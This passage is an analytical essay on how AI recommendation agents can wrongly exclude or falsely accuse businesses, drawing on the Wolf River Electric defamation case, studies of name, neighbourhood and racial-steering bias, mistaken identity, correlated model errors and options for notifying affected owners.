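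Several things made this easier for Wolf River than it would be for Marino's. Google displayed the accusation, so customers could repeat it. Many of those customers had already signed contracts, so the company knew who they were and could ask why they had left. Cancellations are also easier to monitor than total sales. If a firm that usually has five a month suddenly has fifteen, chance is an unlikely cause, because independent cancellations averaging five a month would reach that number less than once in 4,000 months. Marino's would not see this signal, because a diner who asks an agent for a restaurant and never hears of Marino's has no booking there to cancel.

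Even so, Wolf River had to estimate most of its losses. The four customers who left in March 2025 had contracts and proposals worth about $390,000. In a letter to Google, the company claimed it lost $24.7 million in 2024, and it later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). No court has accepted those figures. The company can identify customers who gave a reason, but to count the people who read the claim and never called, it has to rely on the kind of comparison that works poorly for Marino's.

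Even after Wolf River knew about the claim, it couldn't necessarily tell when the claim had gone. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem. But on 11 November 2025, more than a year after Wolf River discovered the claim, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the false statement about a lawsuit, according to PPC Land. An owner who checks only one wording of a search may conclude too early that the problem is over.

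Wolf River sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to a federal court in June. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. That ruling, the latest reported, did not decide whether Google had defamed the company.

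## How names, neighbourhoods and mistaken identity produce false accusations

Google's AI Overview linked Wolf River Electric to a lawsuit the company had never faced. An agent could make a similar mistake by attributing another restaurant's record to Marino's. It could also suspect Marino's without any record, because of the owner's name or origin, or the neighbourhood.

Researchers have studied these errors mostly by recording which people or businesses a model chooses. The studies below can show that a name or place affects that choice, but none tested whether models falsely accuse businesses of discriminating against customers. They therefore can't show how often an agent concludes from a name or place that a business is racist.

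### Names and countries of origin

Gillani and Baig invented family doctors to test whether a name alone affects a recommendation. In each request, they showed a model five short profiles and asked which doctor a patient should book. Each profile gave the doctor's rating, the number and age of the reviews, the fee and the years in practice. It also stated whether the doctor responded to feedback, offered video appointments and belonged to a university hospital system. Each name signalled a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian or South Asian.

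Gillani and Baig drew each feature at random, independently of the others. Doctors with Hispanic names and doctors with White names therefore had the same ratings and fees on average, and their names were the only systematic difference. The 3,024 sets of profiles covered three kinds of patient: someone new in town, someone with a chronic illness and someone without insurance. Seven models gave 40,068 usable answers, some to versions with a different layout or model settings.

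A model picking at random would choose each doctor 20% of the time. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of being chosen by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 cut it by 20 points. Names had much smaller effects. Compared with White-signalled names, Black-signalled names raised the chance by 1.3 points, Hispanic ones by 2.8 and South Asian ones by 2.9, while East Asian ones made no detectable difference. Women's names raised it by 2.5 points compared with men's.

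Experiments on people had suggested the opposite. In a 2004 American study, employers called back applicants with names such as Emily or Greg 50% more often than applicants with identical résumés but names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Gillani and Baig suspect that developers overcorrected when trying to make models fair, though their experiment could not test this.

A doctor lost 20 points when the fee rose by $100, or 0.2 points per dollar, so a woman's name helped about as much as a fee cut of $12.50 (2.5 ÷ 0.2). Names signalling that a doctor was Black helped about as much as a $7 cut, and Hispanic and South Asian names about as much as a $14 cut. Because the model could choose only one of the five doctors, any gain for one group was a loss for the others.

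The models' explanations almost never revealed this. Of 21,143 stated reasons, at most 0.03% mentioned gender and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity, or about six each. A shift of two or three percentage points means that the name changed only a few choices in every hundred, so even fully accurate explanations would have mentioned names only occasionally, though still far more often than 0.03% of the time.

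Six of the seven models were small ones that anyone can download, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Customers mostly use larger and newer models. Gillani and Baig also found that some names did better than others signalling the same group, by more than chance would explain, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may come from how familiar particular names are.

The researchers also tried 50 of the profile sets on each of four Claude models and got different results. Those models chose doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose doctors with Black-signalled names 9% of the time and those with White-signalled names 19% of the time. The differences may not be real, because each figure is based on only about 50 profiles and the answers came from a coding tool instead of the main study's set-up. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that its own model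 favours minority names just because seven others did.

None of the invented doctors had been accused of anything. A model could favour Hispanic names among doctors with clean profiles and still treat a complaint as more credible when the doctor is Hispanic. A paired test that varied both the name and the accusation could show whether this happens.

There is one documented case of a model treating a product's origin as a reason to doubt that it was ethical. In *OPTAGENT*, Handa, Blincoe and colleagues (2025) built simulated shoppers, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether rewording a customer's search on the online marketplace Etsy brought up better products. One was "Michael", a 41-year-old software engineer who likes durable goods and prefers sustainable and ethical brands where possible.

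When Michael's search returned an action figure from China, the model described it as a direct match, affordable and quick to arrive. It added that the figure's Chinese origin might not suit a shopper who cares about ethical sourcing, without citing anything the seller or factory had done. Handa and colleagues labelled this racial bias and wrote that the model had incorrectly assumed the product was of lower quality or unethically sourced.

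Handa and colleagues stopped giving the shoppers personalities and instead varied how random each one's answers were. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove biases already in the model. The action figure is a single example, and they don't report how often such remarks occurred or whether this one lowered the product's score.

The example is still closer to a false accusation than anything in the study of doctors. Michael's preference for ethical brands gave the model a reason to look for wrongdoing. The model had no information about the seller's conduct, so it relied on the country. Something similar could happen when a user asks an agent to avoid restaurants that discriminate, since most restaurants have no record either way. If a gay couple asks for somewhere welcoming, an agent might rule out a restaurant because its owners come from a country with harsh laws against homosexuality,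 even if those owners have served gay customers for years.

An operator could require its agent to identify a specific event at a specific business before holding anything against that business. This rule should prevent some guesses of this kind. It would do less to prevent the small, unstated preferences that Gillani and Baig measured, because the models gave other reasons for those choices.

### Neighbourhoods

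An agent could also judge a restaurant by where it is. In the largest study of how models treat restaurants in different neighbourhoods, Chen and colleagues covered 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, Chicago, Houston, New York and San Francisco. For each neighbourhood, they put requests from 320 fictional users to five models, once with no list of restaurants and once with a fixed list, for a total of 972,800 requests.

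When given no list, the models had to name ten restaurants within five kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre. On average, 31.1% of the names matched no real restaurant in the area, and the models never mentioned 94.2% of the real ones. Newer models did slightly better. GPT-4o-mini left out 97.7% of the real restaurants, while GPT-6 Luna left out 91.1%.

Web search didn't help the overlooked restaurants. With search on, GPT-6 Luna overlooked significantly more restaurants in three of the five cities. The neighbourhoods that did badly without search also tended to do badly with it (correlation 0.93).

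Even with the fixed lists, the models never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on average. Chen and colleagues compared the share of overlooked restaurants with seven traits of the neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood trait | Restaurants overlooked without a list | Restaurants overlooked with a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| More Yelp reviews per restaurant | Fewer | Fewer |
| More visits to restaurants | Fewer | No clear link |
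| Denser population | Fewer | More |
| Wider mix of incomes | More | No clear link |
| More university graduates | No clear link | More |
| More people walking to work | No clear link | More |
| Higher median income | No clear link | No clear link |

Only the number of reviews had the same association in both tests. Dense neighbourhoods did better when the models worked from memory, but worse when they chose from lists of equal length. The associations were small. Density had the strongest one in the fixed-list test, where the share of overlooked restaurants was about 1.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in density.

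The models invented more restaurants in richer neighbourhoods, but income did not predict how many real ones they overlooked in either test. Chen and colleagues suggest that richer areas may have more niche restaurants that locals know well but few people write about.

The result for income is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. Chen and colleagues measured income inside each neighbourhood's boundary, but the restaurants came from anywhere within five kilometres of its centre. A poor neighbourhood and a rich one next to it would share many restaurants, which would hide much of any difference between them. The researchers counted reviews and visits across the whole five-kilometre radius, so a link with either was more likely to show.

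Race was not one of the seven traits, so the study can't show whether models treat restaurants in mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods alike. Because it compared different restaurants in different places, it also can't separate the effect of an address from that of the restaurant.

The number of reviews a restaurant has seems to matter more than its rating in whether AI models recommend it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of individual restaurants, the number of Yelp reviews was about 14 times as strongly associated with being recommended as the Yelp rating was. Ibrahim and Zaki found a similar pattern. With search on, the restaurants recommended by the commercial model in their study had 2.9 times as many Google reviews as a typical restaurant, but their average rating was only 0.11 stars higher.

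A business that an agent overlooks for lack of reviews has been omitted rather than excluded. In another example from Handa and colleagues, a simulated shopper rated a product only partly relevant because it had no reviews, although it was exactly what the customer had searched for. Although nobody seems to have tested this, having few reviews might also make an accusation more damaging, because one bad report makes up more of what an agent finds about a restaurant with 12 reviews than about one with 400.

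Models have also learned to associate places with race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* by asking seven models to recommend ZIP codes (US postal areas) to people buying a home in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The buyer's race was given as Black, Hispanic or White, or was not stated. The models had no internet access, so they could use only what they had learned in training.

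Samad and colleagues, some of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organization, tested models for steering, which means directing buyers to areas according to their race. For example, they checked whether a model recommended a ZIP code to Black buyers more often when more of its residents were Black. When buyers gave only their race, at least one model showed this pattern for Black buyers in all four cities, and at least one showed the same pattern for White buyers. At least one also showed it for Hispanic buyers in at least three of the cities.

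A link found in one model in one city is weak evidence of steering. If an auditor tests seven models at the 5% level, there is about a 30% chance that at least one shows a link by luck. But luck is unlikely to produce links for nearly every group in every city. The results for White buyers are more doubtful, because a model that sent everyone to mostly White areas would also appear to steer White buyers.

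More models steered buyers once they described what they wanted. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side to Black families. Those ZIP codes often scored low on an index of income, employment and housing. The models mainly recommended the North Side to other families with the same preferences.

The wording of buyers' preferences seems to have mattered. Some buyers asked for subjective qualities such as safety, walkability and community. Those who mentioned only their budget and commuting distance generally saw no steering outside Houston. Similarly, a model's associations may influence its answer more when a diner asks for "a nice, safe area" than when a diner asks for a table within ten minutes' walk.

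When buyers in Houston described their preferences, models steered Black buyers away from areas with more Black residents, rather than towards them as in the other cities. An audit's findings in one city may therefore not hold in another.

Samad and colleagues changed the buyer's race and kept the available places the same. Their results show that models can link even a five-digit code with race. They don't show what a neighbourhood's name triggers by itself, or whether it affects how a model judges a business. The models tested were also older.

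If an agent treated a business's neighbourhood as evidence of misconduct, it would usually be wrong about that business. Suppose 2% of restaurants in one district discriminate and 1% in another. A restaurant in the first district is twice as likely to discriminate, but there is still a 98% chance it doesn't.

### Mistaken identity

An agent may rely only on documented events and still attach one to the wrong business, as happens to Marino's.

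Ibrahim and Zaki's study gives an idea of how easily names mislead, although they didn't look for accusations. They asked a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers, with search off and then on. They also put the same kinds of question, without search, to an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Only 4% of the doctors the open-weight model named matched the official registry for the right city, compared with 11% for the commercial model without search. Turning search on raised the commercial model's match rate from 33% to 71% for nursing homes, but only from 48% to 53% for hospitals and from 44% to 52% for advisers.

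Even a match may be a coincidence, so Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this. All their questions about doctors asked for primary care, and 13.5% of clinicians in the national registry work in that field. If a model had found suitable doctors, far more than 13.5% of its matches should be in primary care. For the commercial model, 79.9% of matches were in primary care without search and 97.9% with it. For the open-weight model, the figure was 11.4%, about what random names would give, which suggests that almost all of its few matches were invented names that happened to belong to real clinicians.

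Ibrahim and Zaki also shuffled the first names and surnames that the open-weight model had produced, and 69% of the resulting names belonged to a clinician somewhere in the country. A matching name is therefore very weak evidence that someone is the right person.

When the commercial model named doctors from memory, nearly half of the names that had no match in the central city belonged to a clinician elsewhere. Probably few of those clinicians work in the city's suburbs, because when Ibrahim and Zaki included the suburbs in their check, the share of names that matched rose only from 10.8% to 12.9%.

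Business names can be more distinctive than personal names. None of the unmatched advisory firms checked had a name that belonged to a registered firm elsewhere. A restaurant's family name is probably less distinctive, like a doctor's name, because unrelated families called Marino can each open a restaurant.

Ibrahim and Zaki had to correct mistakes of this kind in their own software. Their first version compared names and cities but not states, so it confused places such as Miami, Florida, and Miami, Oklahoma. They also tried counting two names as a match if one contained all the distinctive words of the other. This worked for hospitals, where it linked "UCLA Medical Center" to "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center", but most of the extra matches for nursing homes and advisory firms were wrong.

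They found these errors by checking samples by hand, and fixed them before calculating any results. They also discarded every name that matched more than one entry. An agent could likewise ignore an accusation when it can't tell which business is accused. It would then miss some restaurants that discriminate but have common names, but it would no longer punish Marino's for sharing a name with another restaurant.

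Search also affects whether agents favour or avoid firms with bad records. US investment advisers must report criminal charges and convictions, regulatory penalties and certain court findings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Ibrahim and Zaki counted how many of the recommended firms had at least one such record. Because large firms are more likely to have one, they also looked separately at firms with more than 100 employees:

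| Group of advisory firms | All firms with a record | Large firms with a record |
|---|---|---|
| SEC registry | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| Recommended by the open-weight model, no search | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| Recommended by the commercial model, no search | 18.3% | 31.5% |
| Recommended by the commercial model, with search | 1.7% | 8.8% |

Without search, 18.3% of the commercial model's recommendations were firms with misconduct records, 3.6 times the registry's rate of 5.1%. Part of the excess came from a few large firms that the model recommended repeatedly. When Ibrahim and Zaki counted each firm once, the figure fell to 9.0%, still well above the registry's rate.

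They suggest that a model working from memory names the firms that people have written about most, and that people write a lot about penalties. If so, bad publicity can make a model more likely to recommend a firm. The scandal at the other Marino's might bring the family restaurant some customers if a model has learned that the name is well known without connecting it to the scandal.

The shift towards smaller firms explains only part of the improvement when search was on, because the model also chose cleaner firms among the large ones. About a fifth of the web pages it cited for advisers were on government sites, mostly adviser registries. The share was over a third for nursing homes, and the homes the model recommended had an average official rating of 4.44 stars, compared with 2.88 for homes in the same areas. This fits with agents acting on official records when they find them, though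 a citation doesn't prove that the page affected the choice.

For restaurants, the model cited no government pages. An official registry usually identifies each firm by number and address, but an agent looking into Marino's would have to rely on reviews and news, which may give little more than a name and a city. Search could therefore protect customers from bad advisers and still expose restaurants to more mistaken identity, because it brings up old reports that a model might never have recalled from memory.

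Matching a record to the right firm doesn't determine how much the record should count. The SEC's records include criminal charges as well as convictions, and Ibrahim and Zaki treated all entries as equal, although the entries vary greatly in severity. They point out that the records describe past events, not a firm's current behaviour. They also declined to publish any table linking named firms or doctors to misconduct, because such a link could damage someone's reputation out of context.

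Errors also depend on where the user lives. When the commercial model didn't use search, 53.4% of the advisers it named in the largest third of metropolitan areas matched the registry, compared with 36.6% in the smallest third. With search, there was no clear difference. An agent that doesn't search is therefore more likely to give made-up or misplaced names to a user in a small city than to one in a large city.

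Searching costs money, however. Ibrahim and Zaki paid $20 for about 2,000 answers without search and $163 for the same questions with it, or roughly one cent and eight cents per answer. The price rose because the provider charged for each lookup and the model made five to seven per answer. Confirming that a report is about the right restaurant might take several more. An operator may be reluctant to pay for those on every request, but it could reserve them for when the agent is about to exclude a business.

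The price of search also matters to auditors. An auditor who saved money by testing the commercial model only without search would have concluded that it favours advisers with misconduct records, while customers whose agents search would have been getting the opposite. Ibrahim and Zaki tested only one commercial model, through its API and in English, so other agents may respond to search differently.

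### Why most flagged businesses could be innocent

Suppose an operator builds a flag that marks businesses as likely discriminators, and that the flag is fairly accurate. It catches 90% of the businesses that discriminate and wrongly marks only 5% of those that don't. If 1% of businesses discriminate, then among 10,000 businesses there are 100 discriminators and 9,900 innocent ones. The flag marks 90 of the discriminators and 495 of the innocent businesses:

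495 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 85%

About 85% of the flagged businesses are innocent, because there are so many more innocent businesses to flag by mistake. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows what share of businesses discriminate or how accurate such a flag would be.

Catching more discriminators would hardly help. If the flag caught all 100, about 83% of the flagged businesses would still be innocent. Flagging fewer innocent businesses would help much more. If the flag marked 1% of innocent businesses instead of 5%, about 52% of the flagged businesses would be innocent, and if it marked 0.1%, about 10% would be.

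The share of flagged businesses that are innocent also depends on how common discrimination is among the businesses the operator checks. If 10% of them discriminated, only a third of the flagged businesses would be innocent. The operator could therefore lower that share by checking only businesses that someone has complained about. But if it matched complaints to businesses by name alone, it would check the family restaurant because of complaints about the other Marino's.

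An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose businesses in two districts are equally likely to discriminate, but the flag wrongly marks 5% of the innocent ones in one district and 10% in the other. An innocent owner in the second district is twice as likely to be accused, and about 92% of the flagged businesses there are innocent. The same would happen if an agent believed complaints more readily when the owner had a certain kind of name.

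An operator could check each flagged business again before excluding it. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 of the discriminators and about 25 of the innocent businesses would fail both. Innocent businesses would then make up about 23% of those excluded, down from 85%. But if the second check is another search for the name "Marino's", it will probably find the same newspaper report and repeat the mistake. The second check would have to use different evidence, such as the restaurant's address and opening date.

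## Whether different agents make the same mistakes

A second agent helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. If one agent confuses the two restaurants called Marino's, customers might still find the family's restaurant through another agent that can tell the two apart.

Suppose five agents each wrongly exclude 2% of 10,000 innocent businesses, or 200 each. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five exclude a particular business is 0.02⁵, or about one in 300 million. If their errors coincide exactly, all five exclude the same 200 businesses:

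| Agents that exclude the business | Businesses, if errors are independent | Businesses, if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,039 | 9,800 |
| One | 922 | 0 |
| Two | 38 | 0 |
| Three or four | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 200 |

Both cases have 1,000 wrongful exclusions. If each agent brings in 5% of a business's trade, the average loss across the 10,000 businesses is 0.5% either way. But nearly all the affected businesses lose 5% when the errors are independent, whereas 200 businesses lose 25% each when they coincide, and customers of those 200 can't reach them by switching agents.

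A 25% loss is easier to notice than a 5% loss. If sales vary by 10% from month to month, an owner needs about three months of records on each side of the change to detect a 25% loss reliably, compared with about 63 months for a 5% loss. But comparing the five agents, as Foundem's founders compared search engines, would show no difference, so the owner would lose a clue to the cause.

Agents can all wrongly exclude the same businesses even if their errors only partly overlap. Suppose a quarter of each agent's wrongful exclusions come from one shared source and the rest are independent. The correlation between any two agents' errors would be only about 0.25, but all five agents would still exclude the same 50 or so of the 10,000 businesses.

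### What agents have in common

Many models learn from the same web pages, so several may have learned the old report about the other Marino's. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. They measured what they call outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every model fails ÷ product of the models' failure rates

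Independent errors would give a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that the models tend to fail the same people. The researchers trained sets of small models on data such as German credit records. In some sets, the models all learned from the same examples, while in others each model learned from separate examples drawn from the same data. Models that shared examples had a higher ratio, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so checking each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the difference.

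With US census data, the ratio stayed near 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals. An auditor who only compares groups of restaurant owners could therefore miss individual restaurants that every agent fails.

Operators may also build their agents on the same base model, a general model that a company adapts for its own product. The evidence is mixed on whether this leads agents to make the same mistakes. When Bommasani and colleagues adapted a shared image model to different tasks, the resulting models failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch on one set of celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that the shared model's broader training kept it from learning quirks of those photographs. In their language experiments, the method that left the shared model unchanged produced the most overlap in failures.

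Agents built on different models can still rely on the same search results. Pitenin describes Google Places, Google's database of businesses, as a main source for the assistants in the Bali study. Review sites have less in common. Pitenin cites a 2021 study in which Li and Hecht found that Yelp and Google Maps gave the same restaurants different ratings and that their top-ten lists for a city barely overlapped. Agents that use different review sites might disagree about which restaurants are good but still all find the same newspaper report.

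A shared list of flagged businesses would be the most direct way for different agents to make the same mistake. If several operators bought the list from one supplier, a single wrong entry would make all their agents exclude Marino's. No operator is publicly known to use such a list, but employers already share suppliers of hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues report that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one firm, HireVue. A shared list would at least be easy to correct, since the supplier could delete the entry for everyone. If the error came from training text, each operator would have to deal with it separately.

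### Restaurants that every model overlooks

In Chen and colleagues' restaurant audit, all five models overlooked the same 18.8% of the listed restaurants. If each model had overlooked restaurants independently at the average rate of 41.5%, the share overlooked by all five would have been about 1.2% (0.415⁵).

Chen and colleagues' own estimate for independent models is 2.0%, so the observed figure is about nine times what chance would produce. They used each model's rate across all the restaurants combined. Their published figures imply that these rates averaged about 46%, and 0.46⁵ is about 2%. Differences between the models' rates can't explain why 2.0% is higher than 1.2%, because unequal rates with the same average give a smaller product.

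If the models had agreed completely, all five would have overlooked about 46% of the restaurants. The actual overlap was well above chance but far from complete. The correlation between any two models ranged from 0.34 to 0.52. All five models also recommended the same 24.2% of restaurants at least once, compared with 4.3% expected by chance.

Two of the five models came from OpenAI and two from Google, so some agreement is unsurprising. If each company's two models had overlooked exactly the same restaurants, and models from different companies were independent, all five would have overlooked about 0.46³, or 10%, of the restaurants. That is about half the observed figure, so having the same maker doesn't fully explain the agreement.

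Some of the agreement may be justified, since good agents should all avoid a restaurant with terrible food. But the lists gave only names and addresses, so the models could judge quality only from what they had learned in training. Their choices tracked review counts much more closely than ratings, so they probably overlooked many restaurants because little had been written about them. If each list was always in the same order, the models may also have passed over restaurants in the same positions.

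These are omissions, and nobody seems to have measured whether agents make the same false accusations. An auditor could measure this by running the paired test on several agents with the same restaurants and accusations. The auditor would then compare the number of innocent restaurants that every agent dropped with the number expected by chance.

### Different winners, same losers

Agents often disagree about which businesses to recommend. In Pitenin's study, any two assistants shared about 10 to 14 of their 20 most recommended venues. Pitenin calls this low agreement, though two lists of 20 drawn at random from thousands of venues would usually share none. Pitenin also cites a study of 50 brands in which models agreed on the top brand only 41.6% of the time.

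Agents can recommend different businesses and still leave out the same ones. Suppose a town has 100 restaurants, every agent ignores the same 60, and each picks ten at random from the other 40. No agent would ever name any of the 60, but a customer who compared two agents' lists might think they covered the town well, because the lists would share only two or three names on average.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models from six companies, which give some idea of which judgments models share. In one experiment, models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. Most of the sellers were not widely known, so the models had to compare their offers. A Llama model and a Qwen model put more weight on price than the others did, while a Mistral model put more on ratings and customer feedback.

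Users' instructions also affected which seller an agent chose. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to prioritize delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Different models and users may therefore spread orders across sellers.

The models agreed more about familiar names. Khan and colleagues showed them pairs of items with the same content but different sources, such as two news outlets or two online shops. Where models had strong preferences, their rankings of the sources were strongly correlated, possibly because they were trained on much of the same web text. In a separate test with real news articles, telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preferences and sometimes strengthened them.

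Later training can change these preferences. Two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences after one was trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. So two agents with the same base model won't necessarily trust the same businesses.

The study didn't test accusations, but it suggests that agents may disagree about an unknown seller's offer but agree about a name with a reputation. If so, several agents might avoid the name "Marino's" because of the old scandal. Khan and colleagues also found that models tended to rank a source similarly under names that looked alike. They warn that impersonators could use this to borrow a good reputation. An innocent restaurant with a similar name could also acquire a bad one.

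### Correlated errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. One set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions had three wrong answers per question, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Among the 71 models tested, the average pair agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. In another set, covering 349 models, the average pair agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% expected from random choice.

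Models from the same company agreed more often on these questions, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. This may be because accurate models mostly fail on questions where a wrong answer is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. If the pattern also holds for newer models, better agents could make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

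A customer can't always tell from the makers' names whether two models are independent. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When the 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result shows that firms using different models can still all reject many of the same people.

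Correlated errors also weaken the second check that an operator might make before excluding a business. In the earlier example, an independent second check cut the number of innocent businesses flagged from 495 to about 25. If the second model instead repeated half of the first model's false positives, about 248 innocent businesses would still be flagged, roughly three for each of the 81 flagged businesses that do discriminate.

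Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes.

### Whether shared algorithms make decisions worse overall

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

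In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm has its own assessor, who ranks the candidates correctly half the time and at random the other half. The two people hired are then worth 12.71 in total on average.

Now suppose both firms can use an algorithm that ranks the candidates correctly 53% of the time and at random otherwise. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the people they hire are worth only 12.65 in total. The firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, so a bad list affects both firms. With separate assessors, the second firm would get a fresh judgment. In this example, the loss disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time.

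The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture could even help applicants on average, because those who get offers tend to get several and can choose between them. Kim and colleagues' simulation supported this, as applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every firm used the same model, though that average left out applicants who found no job.

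Results about overall welfare don't show whether agents treat Marino's acceptably. If all agents exclude the restaurant, its competitors gain most of the customers it loses, so restaurants as a whole may lose little. Kleinberg and Raghavan themselves distinguish the overall quality of decisions from the harm to individuals whom a shared algorithm excludes from a market.

### Creel and Hellman on exclusion across a whole field

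Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask when an arbitrary decision by an algorithm wrongs someone. They call a decision arbitrary when the method behind it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims well. In one of their examples, a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The manager may miss good staff, but Creel and Hellman think this wrongs none of the rejected applicants, because the manager has no duty to them to pursue the firm's interests efficiently. Their reasoning supports the view that a customer is free to avoid a restaurant for a poor reason.

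Creel and Hellman think scale changes this. Suppose the few graduates of a certain college in an algorithm's training data all happened to default on loans. Other graduates of that college can borrow elsewhere if only one lender uses the algorithm, but they may be unable to borrow at all if most lenders use it. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of so many important opportunities needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't help the lenders. A rule that does help them may still be unjustified if the harm is great enough.

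On this view, the wrong is exclusion across a whole field, which Creel and Hellman call systemic exclusion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) relates it to outcome homogenization and to what Ifeoma Ajunwa calls algorithmic blackballing. Creel and Hellman support breaking up algorithmic monopolies but warn that competing companies may train their algorithms on the same data and reject the same people. They also suggest adding randomness to decisions so that the same people don't lose every time.

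Agents' answers vary a lot, which gives Marino's some protection. If the old report only reduces how often each agent names the restaurant from 30 to 25 of every 100 answers, even a mistake shared by all five doesn't exclude it. Customers can also still find it without an agent. Creel and Hellman consider exclusion from a less important field less serious, and losing restaurant customers may matter less than being unable to get any job. But the family may depend on the restaurant for its income, and the exclusion would be more serious if most customers came to rely on agents.

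Every agent may also have a good reason to exclude the same business, so their agreement doesn't show by itself that they have made a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of people who want to work as lawyers without passing the bar exam, whom every law firm should reject. Similarly, if the other Marino's still turns customers away because of their race, five agents that all avoid it may be right.

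Creel and Hellman's argument is less convincing when only one agent makes a mistake. An operator whose agent treats an innocent restaurant as racist seems to wrong its owners even if every other agent recommends it. If five agents make independent errors, about 961 of the 10,000 innocent businesses lose some trade, about 922 of them through a single agent. If an isolated error wronged no one, none of those 922 businesses would have a complaint, and spreading errors at random would be an improvement.

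Creel and Hellman can partly answer this objection, because they accept that an isolated arbitrary decision can matter when it affects some other right. A right not to be falsely accused might qualify. But if that right explains why the mistake is wrong, the operator owes Marino's a correction no matter how many other agents recommend the business.

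## Whether businesses can be told without helping cheats or exposing customers

An operator that owes Marino's a correction needs a way to reach the family. The message shouldn't reveal who asked for a table. It also shouldn't help the other Marino's hide that it really did turn customers away because of their race.

The operator could do this in at least five ways. It could notify a business when it records a flag against it, which is an entry in the operator's own files that marks the business as a wrongdoer. It could run a page where owners look up their own business, or issue periodic reports of how often its agent named each business. It could show customers a public warning label beside the business's name. Or it could open a correction channel, where owners can send in facts without waiting to be accused.

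What an owner could learn depends on where the exclusion comes from:

| Form of disclosure | Operator's rule or list | User's instruction | Agent's guess about the user's values | Model's own tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a recorded flag | Yes | If the agent records it | If the agent records it | No |
| Look-up page | Yes, if the owner looks | If the agent records it | If the agent records it | No |
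| Periodic counts | Yes | If the agent records it | Perhaps a fall, but not its cause | Perhaps a fall, but not its cause |
| Public warning label | Only what the operator displays | No | No | No |
| Correction channel | No | No | No | No |

An operator can notify a business when a person or a program has recorded a decision about it. If the operator's staff add Marino's to a list of alleged discriminators, the operator can write to the family that day. An agent can also record that it removed the restaurant because a user told it to avoid places that discriminate. In that case, the operator shouldn't write the same evening, because the family might connect the message with someone who had just phoned about a table for six. It could instead explain that its agent links a certain newspaper report to their restaurant, which reveals nothing about any customer.

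If a model has only a general tendency to avoid the name Marino's, the operator has no flag to report. The operator could promise to notify every flagged business, keep that promise and never write to Marino's. The family might then take the silence as proof that nothing was wrong.

A look-up page would use the same records as a notice, but the operator wouldn't have to find a working email address, and the family wouldn't have to decide whether a strange message is a scam. They would, however, have to think of looking. The operator would also have to check who is asking, or competitors could browse for accusations. It could send a code by post to the restaurant's address, which would help distinguish the two restaurants called Marino's. The page would be more useful if it listed the reports that the agent connects with the business, including those that didn't lead the agent to exclude it.

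With a public warning label, the agent names Marino's, shows the accusation and lets the customer decide. The family can find the label by asking the agent about their restaurant, as long as every user sees the same one. But an agent could still mention the restaurant less often without showing a label. A mistaken label also spreads a false accusation to every customer who reads it.

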